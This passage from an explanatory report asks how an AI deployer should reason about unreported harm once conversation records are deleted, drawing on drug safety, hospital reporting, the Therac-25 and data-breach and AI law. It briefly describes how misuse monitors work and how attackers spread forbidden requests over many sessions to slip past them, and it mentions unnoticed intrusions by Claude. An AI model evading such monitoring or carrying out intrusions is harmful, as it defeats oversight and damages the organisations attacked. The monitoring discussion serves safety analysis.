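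Another order in the case required OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The order could not recover chats that were already gone, and OpenAI said it didn't apply to zero-retention customers, whose data the company had never kept.

### The case for deleting records

Keeping records harms users whose conversations become evidence in someone else's lawsuit. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argues that people's conversations with AI may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". OpenAI has an interest in making that argument, but users have made similar arguments against the company. A proposed class action filed in September 2026 alleges that outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review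 Millions Of Private Chats*.

A log of 100 million conversations is a target for thieves, and a breach could hurt far more people than the failure the deployer was looking for. Privacy can also make the chatbot safer, because someone who worries about who might read the conversation may not mention an illness or a second medicine that should change the chatbot's answer.

A deployer can have a very good reason to delete its records, but the user in hospital can't infer from that reason what the records contained. If the deployer deleted them, it should say that it can't tell whether anyone else was affected. Many users might accept that answer to keep their privacy.

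### Keeping less, or checking before deletion

One compromise is to delete the text and keep the metadata. Anthropic does a version of this under zero-retention contracts, where it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. When a failure has a known trigger, investigators can learn a good deal from times, account identifiers and model versions. For example, they could count the requests affected by Claude's routing bug from records of which server handled each request, without reading any answers.

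Metadata is much less useful for detecting bad advice. The log might show that a user asked about health on a certain date and that a classifier gave the conversation a low score for self-harm, but not what advice the chatbot gave. Once the text is gone, the deployer can't check whether the classifier was right or run a better one on the conversation.

A deployer can instead run its checks on each conversation before deleting it. This covers all the traffic, including traffic from customers who would never agree to storage. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that this isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, and each might look like a minor failed attempt on its own.

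That objection matters less for the bad advice, which is all in one conversation. The larger problem is that the deployer has to know what to look for before the failure happens. If nobody had written a check for advice to stop a medicine, adding one after the hospital case would cover only later conversations. But if the model and its users haven't changed, a month of new traffic with no failures is still evidence that the earlier rate was low, though not that it was zero.

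### Searching in a sealed environment

In principle, a deployer could store encrypted records and let only an approved program read them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data from the machine's operator while a program works on it. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program is running. After the hospital case, the deployer could run a search for similar advice inside the sealed environment and receive only a count. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved difficulties.

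In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system that preserves some monitoring for misuse while protecting customers' privacy. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing checks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags to the customer, whose own staff review them.

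Neither system would support a claim that no one else was affected. Both look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, rather than mistakes in medical advice, and both cover only business customers. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI's system keeps only conversations that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects, which it encrypts and holds in the customer's storage for 30 days. If it sampled 1% of the conversations the classifier didn't refer, a case the classifier had missed would have only a 1% chance of being available for a later search. Anthropic's flags go to each customer separately, so Anthropic would need reports from its customers to count cases across all of them.

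Outsiders also have to trust the design. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the companies' software must be able to read the data even if their employees can't, and that neither company had published an independent audit.

Planted cases suit a sealed search because artificial conversations contain nobody's private information. The deployer can use them to test the search's recall without anyone reading a real conversation.

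### Opening some records and asking users

A count from a sealed search will include false alarms, and someone has to open the matching records to remove them. The deployer can allow this under a narrow rule. For example, if the search matches 400 of the 100 million conversations, two approved reviewers could open only those 400, and only to check for this failure, while a log they can't alter records each one they open. Anthropic already keeps a log like that when its reviewers read retained conversations.

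An elusion test would go beyond what this rule allows, because reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations from people who have nothing to do with the incident. Using planted cases instead avoids that intrusion.

The deployer can also ask users, even without access to their conversations. It needs only a list of accounts that used the model version concerned. The message could describe the bad advice, tell users to check with a doctor before changing a medicine, and ask anyone who received similar advice to share the conversation. Users can often still open their own chat history when the deployer's staff can't.

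Many people won't reply to the message, perhaps including the worst affected. Suppose the probability of another case starts at 20%, and another affected user would have a 20% chance of replying. If nobody replies, the probability falls to about 17%. Adding the search of the last 30 days' records lowers it to about 13%, assuming that the two methods miss cases independently. The message may also do good that these figures don't measure, because a user who is still following the advice can stop, whether or not they reply.

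## What silence means in drug safety and incident reporting

A deployer whose only evidence is that it has received no other reports needs to know what share of affected people would have complained. Medical researchers have measured that share many times by counting harm more thoroughly and checking how much of it had been reported.

### Reports without a denominator

A new drug typically goes on sale after trials in a few thousand people. If 3,000 patients took it and none had liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, so regulators keep looking for harm once many more people are taking it. One method is spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a medicine caused harm tells the regulator or the manufacturer. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains that such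 reporting can detect rare and unexpected reactions that trials may miss.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. In March 2026 it began merging them into one, AEMS, which anyone can search. But the FDA warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs, and that they don't indicate on their own how safe a drug is. Some are duplicates or incomplete, and a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the harm. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a notice that visitors must accept before they search. The notice also rules out using the data alone to compare rates between products or over time.

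To calculate a rate, you need the number of people harmed and the number who took the drug, and the database contains neither. Suppose the FDA has 100 reports of liver damage for drug A, which 1 million people take, and 50 for drug B, which 100,000 people take. Drug A has twice as many reports, but drug B has five times as many per patient. If doctors report 2% of the cases on drug A and 20% of those on drug B, there were actually 5,000 cases on A and 250 on B, which makes drug A twice as risky as drug B.

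Even the number of patients can be hard to establish. A manufacturer knows how much of a drug it has sold, but some people stop early or never take it. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) had to compare adverse reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those found per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively looked for reactions.

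### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for reactions in hospitals or general practice, which made it possible to calculate what share had never reached a reporting system. The median share was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

A regulator with a handful of reports about a new drug doesn't know how many reactions each one represents. The number would be about 17 at the median under-reporting rate, but about six at a rate of 82% and 50 at 98%.

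A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. If each reaction independently has a 6% chance of producing a report, it takes 49 reactions for the chance of receiving no reports to fall below 5%. With a 2% chance per reaction, it takes 149.

Some missing reports would have taught regulators little, such as another case of dry mouth from a familiar drug. But Hazell and Shakir found that serious reactions often went unreported too. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for the more serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for the more serious reactions. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

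Toxic epidermal necrolysis is among the hardest drug reactions to overlook, because the patient's skin comes off in sheets. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years in which only 4% had reached the national reporting programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report. A reporting rate measured in one place may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the illnesses are similar.

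People also can't report a reaction they haven't recognised. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed healthcare professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a reaction. Of those, 43 indicated that they had never noticed one. Some of them had probably treated a patient with a drug reaction and attributed the symptoms to something else. If nobody connects an illness with the drug, there will be no reports, however many cases occur.

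### Finding signals in the mix of reports

Disproportionality analysis lets statisticians work without the missing denominator by comparing the mix of reports about one drug with the mix of reports about all the others. To investigate whether a hypothetical new drug causes liver failure, for example, they would check whether liver failure makes up a larger share of the reports about that drug than of the reports about other drugs.

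| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio, which is 3 here. If *a* and *b* are the two counts in the top row, and *c* and *d* are the two below them, the ratio is

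[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

Analysts often call a result a signal, meaning a possible problem worth investigating, if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The new drug easily meets all three criteria.

Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all reports equally. If doctors reported half as many reactions of every kind, all four numbers would halve and the ratio would still be 3. But a ratio of 3 doesn't mean the drug triples the risk of liver failure, because the calculation doesn't include how many people took the drug or how many of them stayed well.

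A dangerous drug can also produce no signal. Suppose the new drug often causes headaches, and patients send in another 3,000 reports about them. The 30 cases of liver failure are now 0.75% of 4,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 0.75, even though the number of patients with liver failure hasn't changed.

Reports about a different drug can hide the problem too. If a scandal over an old painkiller brings in 20,000 more reports of liver failure, the share for other drugs rises to about 2.9% and the new drug's ratio falls to about 1. Statisticians call this masking, and they can correct for it by leaving out the painkiller's reports if they realise it is the cause.

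Some drug safety problems are discovered outside the reporting system. IntuitionLabs notes that the withdrawal of the heartburn medicine ranitidine in 2020 followed laboratory tests, not a statistical signal in the reports. The tests found an impurity called NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans. If it did harm some patients, few would have blamed a heartburn tablet for a cancer that appeared years later.

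### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Many of the people who took it had arthritis and were old enough that some would have had heart attacks anyway. When a patient had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Even a very detailed report couldn't have shown whether the patient would have avoided the heart attack without it.

Trials could provide better evidence because they had a comparison group. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people, split almost equally. Forty-six people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, and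 Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

If the placebo group is a fair guide, about 26 of the 46 patients would have been ill even without the drug, so reading their case histories one by one would not have revealed the excess.

Linked records supported the same conclusion. Researchers led by David Graham of the FDA studied the prescriptions and medical records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. They found that serious heart disease was more common among patients on rofecoxib than among those on celecoxib, a similar drug. The study didn't depend on doctors suspecting that a painkiller had caused a heart attack.

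### Counting everyone who took the drug

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system to do this kind of study routinely. The result, Sentinel, uses the records of insurers and health systems, which keep the data on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, how many people started a drug and how many of those went into hospital with liver failure. Each organisation runs the program and returns mainly totals. Regulators call this active surveillance because they look for cases instead of waiting for reports.

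A count of zero is useful evidence when the denominator is known. Suppose Sentinel finds 200,000 new users of a drug and none was hospitalized with liver failure. If the records include every admission, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 cases per 100,000 users, or three cases among the 200,000. If the FDA instead knew only that it had received no reports, and doctors report 2% of such cases, there could easily have been 100 cases, because the chance of receiving no reports would still be about 13%.

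A denominator can also correct a false impression of danger. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, an older blood thinner. Doctors already knew that warfarin could cause bleeding, so few reported it. When the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs, it found that bleeding was less common on dabigatran.

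That comparison was fairly crude, because patients who received the new drug may have differed from those who received the old one. In 2014, a larger FDA study of about 134,000 Medicare patients took more account of such differences. It again found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

Sentinel also can't count harm that never leads to a diagnosis. Someone who feels faint for a week, stops taking the tablets and recovers without seeing a doctor won't appear among its cases.

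### Harm that hospital staff don't report

Hospital staff should be good at reporting harm, since they see their patients every day and usually know which treatment each one received. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), tested this by starting from patients' medical records. It used a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and doctors then reviewed the suspicious cases. They identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

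The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event, and got answers about 293 events. Staff had reported 40 of them (14%), including only two of the 18 that led to permanent disability or death. The unreported events included four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients received blood thinners. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so a manager at almost any of them could have concluded from a short list of reports that the hospital was safer than it was.

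According to hospital administrators, staff probably hadn't thought of most of the unreported events as something to report. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. In 5% of all events, the symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. A quarter of all events, though, were of a kind that staff commonly reported but hadn't reported this time.

The 14% may be too low, because the hospitals answered about two years later and may have lost some reports or withheld them for fear of being sued. It could also be too high, because the reviewing doctors could count only harm they could find in the medical records.

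HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the new sample of 770 patients had 299 harmful events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. They had captured 94 of the 266 (35%) and missed 49%, and their answers about the other 16% were unclear. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm.

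Some of the large increase from 14% may be a real improvement, but the new study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, so hospitals may have found more harm mainly by relying less on staff to report it.

Outsiders learned about far fewer events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities but reported only five of them. They voluntarily reported another seven to outside bodies. Someone who relied on those reports would have known about 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%. This count excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which are confidential. Two of the events that hospitals should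 have reported to a state, but didn't, had contributed to a patient's death.

An increase in reports is also ambiguous. In the 2012 study, 10 of the 34 administrators the inspector general interviewed said their data could be hard to interpret, because more reports might mean more harm or just better reporting. A hospital whose staff report everything can easily look more dangerous than one whose staff don't report incidents.

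### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines, which were made by AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what each hospital knew at the time from lawsuits and government documents.

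The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Seven weeks later, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, also received an overdose. AECL sent an engineer, suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines. It told other users to check the position of the machine's turntable, but they later said nobody had told them a patient had been injured.

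In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after radiation treatment with a Therac-25. The hospital's staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, the machine's manufacturer, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine couldn't have caused the stripes, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

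A month after AECL sent that letter, a man in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose that eventually killed him. The hospital's physicist said that he asked AECL about other accidents and that its staff told him they knew of none. An engineering firm checked the machine for electrical faults and found nothing, so the hospital started using it again on 7 April 1986. Four days later the machine overdosed another man, who died within three weeks.

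By then AECL certainly knew about the injury in Hamilton. It had also heard from Yakima, and it learned of a lawsuit by the Marietta patient around this time, if not months earlier. Its staff may have considered Hamilton irrelevant because they thought they had fixed the switch, and Yakima irrelevant because they didn't believe the machine was responsible. But the physicist in Tyler had no chance to judge their relevance for himself. Because AECL didn't count an unexplained injury as an accident, each hospital with an unexplained injury heard that it was the only one.

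Most hospitals' own experience was reassuring too. Six accidents on 11 machines is an average of about 0.55 per machine. If accidents had been independent and equally likely on every machine, a hospital with one machine would have had a 58% chance of seeing none in the whole period, compared with about 0.25% for all 11 machines together. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

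The machine's display gave no warning either. In the first Tyler accident, it showed that the patient had received only 6 of 202 units of radiation. Simulations later suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly a hundred times the intended 180. In Marietta, someone had disabled the feature that printed treatment records, so there was no paper copy to check.

Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, found the trigger by working with the machine's operator, who remembered what she had typed. The overdose happened when someone edited the prescription very quickly. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be.

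A physicist in Chicago then found the same bug in an older machine, the Therac-20, where it had been tripping breakers and blowing fuses for as long as the centre had owned it. Separate safety circuits had prevented any injury, so the absence of injuries had hidden a failure that became deadly once AECL removed those circuits from the next model.

### Why pilots' reports don't give rates

Pilots have an unusually strong incentive to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation. According to doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can use proof of a report to avoid a penalty, though only once every five years. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. It then decided that the programme would work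 better under NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009).

The system received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, but NASA warns against using them as statistics because reporting is voluntary. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude and fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who noticed a confusing sign, and a pilot who strayed without realising it won't report it.

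Suppose pilots' reports of one mistake rise from 200 to 300 in a year. Pilots may have made the mistake 1,000 times in the first year and 1,500 times in the second, and reported 20% of the cases each year. Or they may have made it 1,000 times in both years, but reported 20% of the cases in the first and 30% in the second, perhaps because an article reminded them to. It's impossible to tell from the reports alone whether the mistake became more common or pilots reported a larger share of cases.

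One good report, on the other hand, may be enough to identify a hazard. If a pilot reports that the crew turned towards the wrong point because two points on the route have similar names, an official can rename one of them without knowing how many other crews have made the same mistake. Similarly, the hospital patient's complaint in the running example gives the deployer enough information to start correcting the chatbot's advice, although it doesn't show how many other people received that advice.

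### Complaints about AI systems

An AI deployer usually has far better records than a drug maker, which never sees the patients and doesn't know who took the drug. If a deployer could search its logs but says only that it has had no other reports, it is relying on weaker evidence than it could have obtained.

The deployer also usually knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate complaint rates instead of relying on disproportionality. If one model version receives 12 complaints about medical advice per 10 million conversations and another receives three, the deployer has good reason to examine the first. But the difference could come from a more visible feedback button, because complaint rates don't measure how often the model fails.

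Sometimes a deployer can even measure its own under-reporting. Suppose server records show that a software fault affected 50,000 users, 25 of whom complained, or one in 2,000. If a similar fault later produced no complaints at all, the deployer could rule out, with 95% confidence, only that it had affected about 6,000 users or more. (When the monitor and users' complaints are the only sources, capture-recapture offers a rougher estimate.)

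The one-in-2,000 figure would apply only to faults that users notice about as easily. People complain quickly when a chatbot stops working, but someone who follows bad medical advice may blame the resulting dizziness on their illness. Even organisations with computer systems to protect did not notice Claude's intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

Hazell and Shakir's 94% under-reporting rate can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, because it comes largely from settings where a trained professional saw the patient and could have linked the harm to the drug. Chatbot users often have no such professional, so the share of subtle harm that goes unreported could well be higher than 94%. For outages, under-reporting hardly matters because the deployer will notice them without user reports.

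Even users who realise they were harmed may not know whom to tell. If a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a customer could complain to the pharmacy, the model's developer, a regulator or a doctor, and may not know which company built the model. If several customers complain to different places, each recipient might truthfully say that it had received only one complaint.

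That would put the pharmacy in the same position as the hospital in Yakima. Suppose three businesses each receive one complaint about the same kind of bad advice and ask the model's developer whether anyone else has seen it. If the developer counts only confirmed failures and treats each complaint as unconfirmed, it will tell all three that there are no other cases. The developer could avoid this by telling each business about unconfirmed complaints too. AECL could have told the Yakima hospital about the injured patient in Hamilton without accepting that its machine was to blame in either case.

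## What to presume when the records are silent

Suppose the chatbot in the running example gave its dangerous advice six months ago, during the two weeks a faulty version was in use, and the deployer deletes conversations after 30 days. One user went into hospital and has a screenshot. Account records, which the deployer keeps for longer, show that 200 other people asked the faulty version about the same medicine, but not what it told them. With no conversations left to search, the deployer can't update its initial estimate of the probability that someone else received the advice, but it still has to decide what to tell those 200 people.

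### Two defaults

One possible rule is *no harm until shown*, under which the deployer treats a user as unaffected unless it has evidence about that user in particular. Under the opposite rule, *affected until excluded*, the deployer treats everyone who could have received the bad advice as affected unless it can show otherwise. With complete records, the deployer would list much the same people under either rule, but with no records it would list nobody under the first and all 200 possible recipients under the second.

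The main argument for presuming no harm until it is shown is that most warnings would go to people who don't need them. Suppose the deployer still has the faulty version, re-runs typical questions about the medicine, and gets the bad advice in 3% of the answers. About six of the 200 users would then have received it, and the rest would get a worrying message for nothing. A few of them might start to doubt sound advice and stop taking the medicine, which is what the deployer wants to prevent. The message could also reveal an illness to someone who shares the user's inbox. People who get a lot of these messages will probably stop reading them.

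The rule that users count as affected until they are excluded can also be impossible to follow when a failure has no known trigger. A large chatbot makes mistakes every day, and its deployer can't write to everyone who might have seen each one. The rule gives deployers a reason to keep more of people's private conversations.

On the other side, a user who is still following the bad advice doesn't know anything went wrong, and the deployer may be the only one who can tell them. The deployer also chose the 30-day limit. If harm is presumed absent until shown, a company that deleted everything after a day would almost never have to warn anyone, and the companies with the worst records would have the fewest known victims. The 200 users' silence is also weak evidence that they weren't harmed, since most harm goes unreported even in medicine.

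Which mistake is worse depends on the failure. Let *q* be the probability that a given user received the bad advice, *G* the good that a warning does for someone who received it, and *L* the harm that it does to someone who didn't. Warning everyone does more good than harm on average if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or

*q* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If a useful warning does 100 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold for sending a warning is about 1%, and the deployer should write to the 200 users. If the chatbot had instead recommended a dull film, a useful warning would do no more good than a needless one does harm, and the deployer would need to be at least 50% sure that a warning would be useful before contacting anyone.

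Often the deployer can't estimate *q*. It may have retired the faulty version, or it may not know what its users typed. The choice of default matters most in these cases because it determines who has to produce the evidence.

### The HIPAA presumption

US law already applies a form of affected until excluded to medical records. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Its breach rule, in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), applies when one of these organisations uses or discloses a patient's unencrypted information in a way that the privacy rules don't allow. The law then presumes a breach, and the organisation has to notify the patient unless it can demonstrate a "low probability" that the incident compromised the information. It has to consider at least four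 factors:

- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patient from it
- who used it or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

Suppose a clinic accidentally emails a stranger a link to 200 patients' files and notices 42 days later. If its server logs cover all 42 days and show that nobody opened the link, the clinic can disable it and can probably demonstrate a low probability of compromise. If the logs go back only 30 days, the clinic can't account for the first 12, when the stranger was most likely to click.

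The breach rule doesn't mention missing logs, but it puts the burden of proof on the clinic, so the presumption stands unless the other factors are strong enough to overcome it. They might be if the link had gone to another hospital, which has its own duty to protect patients' data, and that hospital confirmed in writing that it had deleted the email unopened. The rule doesn't say what percentage counts as low. It also has a few exceptions, such as when a staff member opens the wrong file in good faith and the information goes no further.

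Regulators first tried something closer to presuming no harm until it was shown. The 2009 version of the rule let an organisation decide not to notify patients if the incident appeared to pose no significant risk of harm to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New HIPAA Regulations*. The US health department replaced that test with the presumption in 2013. Verrill's *Benefits Law Update* says the change "effectively turns the prior rule on its head", and Mondaq's *Revisions to the Rules on Breach Notification* calls it a significant burden on the organisations concerned.

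The department told organisations to assess the risk to the data instead of the risk to the patient because it wanted to avoid "inconsistent interpretations and results", as Healthcare Compliance Pros' *Determining Breaches Under HIPAA Omnibus* explains. This makes sense, because a clinic can often find out whether anyone opened a file, but seldom whether a leak harmed someone. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to presume that the 200 users received the bad advice, not that all of them came to harm.

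HIPAA also makes it harder for an organisation to benefit from not looking for breaches. The organisation must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and a breach counts as discovered on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it. It must notify each person whose information it reasonably believes was accessed, so it has to work out who they are. If it lacks current contact details for ten or more of them, it must provide a free phone number and either post a notice on its home page for 90 days or use major local media.

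HIPAA's presumption, however, applies only once there has been an improper use or disclosure. The clinic made a mistake with all 200 files, whereas the chatbot may have given most of its 200 users a good answer. Treating all 200 users as affected until excluded would therefore go further than HIPAA does.

### The GDPR's two thresholds

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, sets a lower threshold for reporting a personal data breach to regulators than for telling the people affected. In the text adopted in 2016, Article 33 gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to report it to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell those people only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

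If the clinic with the misdirected link were in Europe, the 12 days without logs would be a reason to tell the authority, because the clinic couldn't easily show that a risk was unlikely. They would be a weaker reason to tell the patients, since a gap in the logs doesn't make a high risk likely, though the sensitivity of medical files might. Once told, the authority could order the clinic to tell the patients. The clinic would also have to give the authority an approximate number of people concerned where possible, and could send missing details later.

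This is a reasonable way to handle doubtful cases, because someone other than the organisation decides whether a warning is worth the alarm it would cause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to tell the authority, too, only when the risk is high, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Regulators would then hear about fewer of the doubtful cases.

Neither law would help the chatbot's users much, because bad advice isn't a leak of personal data and HIPAA doesn't usually cover ordinary chatbot companies.

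### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and incidents apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot that someone asks about a medicine probably isn't high-risk, although a chatbot sold for medical use might be. The Act puts most of the duties on the "provider", which develops a system and offers it under its own name. The company in the running example would be a provider. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a clinic.

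Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how it is working. The text on the European Commission's website lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and any input that led to a match. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. If the chatbot were high-risk, its 30-day limit would normally be too short, and even six months of logs would only just reach back to the failure.

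Article 72 comes closest to requiring a search. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* says providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how their systems perform. But the aim is to check that a system still complies with the Act, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should help providers improve their systems and correct problems in time. A provider could do all of that with a good sample, without identifying any affected users.

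Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as malfunctions, and requires that the malfunction caused or likely caused the harm. The hospital stay could easily meet this test.

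The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline for reporting an incident of 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike HIPAA, the article doesn't count from the day a diligent company would have known. A provider that never hears about an injury has nothing to report, so in practice the duty amounts to a presumption of no harm until harm is shown.

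After reporting, the provider must investigate "the serious incident and the AI system concerned", assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. A regulator could argue that assessing the risk properly requires asking how many other people received the same advice. But the article doesn't mention other cases, and a provider might find the fault, fix it and close the investigation without looking for any.

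Article 73 doesn't require the provider to tell users either. Its reports go to authorities, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for those authorities among the purposes of reporting. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that in sectors like this, companies should report other incidents under the sector's own rules.

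The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports.

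However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts systems on the market before the new dates unless the provider significantly changes their design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. So although Article 73 formally applies now, it is unclear which companies, if any, have to report anything before December 2027. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that is now voluntary.

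The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model. The office can order the provider to retain data it needs to check compliance with the Act. In the example, an order issued today would save the last 30 days of conversations, but the two weeks that matter would already be gone. The office can also fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information, so a company that deleted every relevant record and then told the office "no one else was affected" would risk a fine.

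### Duties on the developers of large models

The AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, whether or not anyone uses those models in a high-risk system. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 sets out how. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also require incident reports from such developers.

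| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Duty to look for further cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious incident that involves the model, including serious harm to one person's health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, in part: signatories review outside sources such as media reports and incident databases |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None stated |
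| RAISE Act | A safety incident of a similar kind | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | None stated |

The hospital stay would probably fall under the code if the model's developer had signed it. The code also asks developers to make it easier for users and for businesses that build on their models to report incidents. This helps when the records have expired, because a news story or a complaint to a pharmacy can still exist after the record of the conversation is gone. But the reports go to regulators, as they do under Article 73.

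The hospital stay almost certainly wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The term covers something like harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, but a wrong answer about a medicine isn't loss of control. Six people hospitalized because of the same bad advice wouldn't qualify either.

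### What to tell the 200 users

No rule described here would clearly make the deployer write to the 200 users, so its choice of default decides what they hear.

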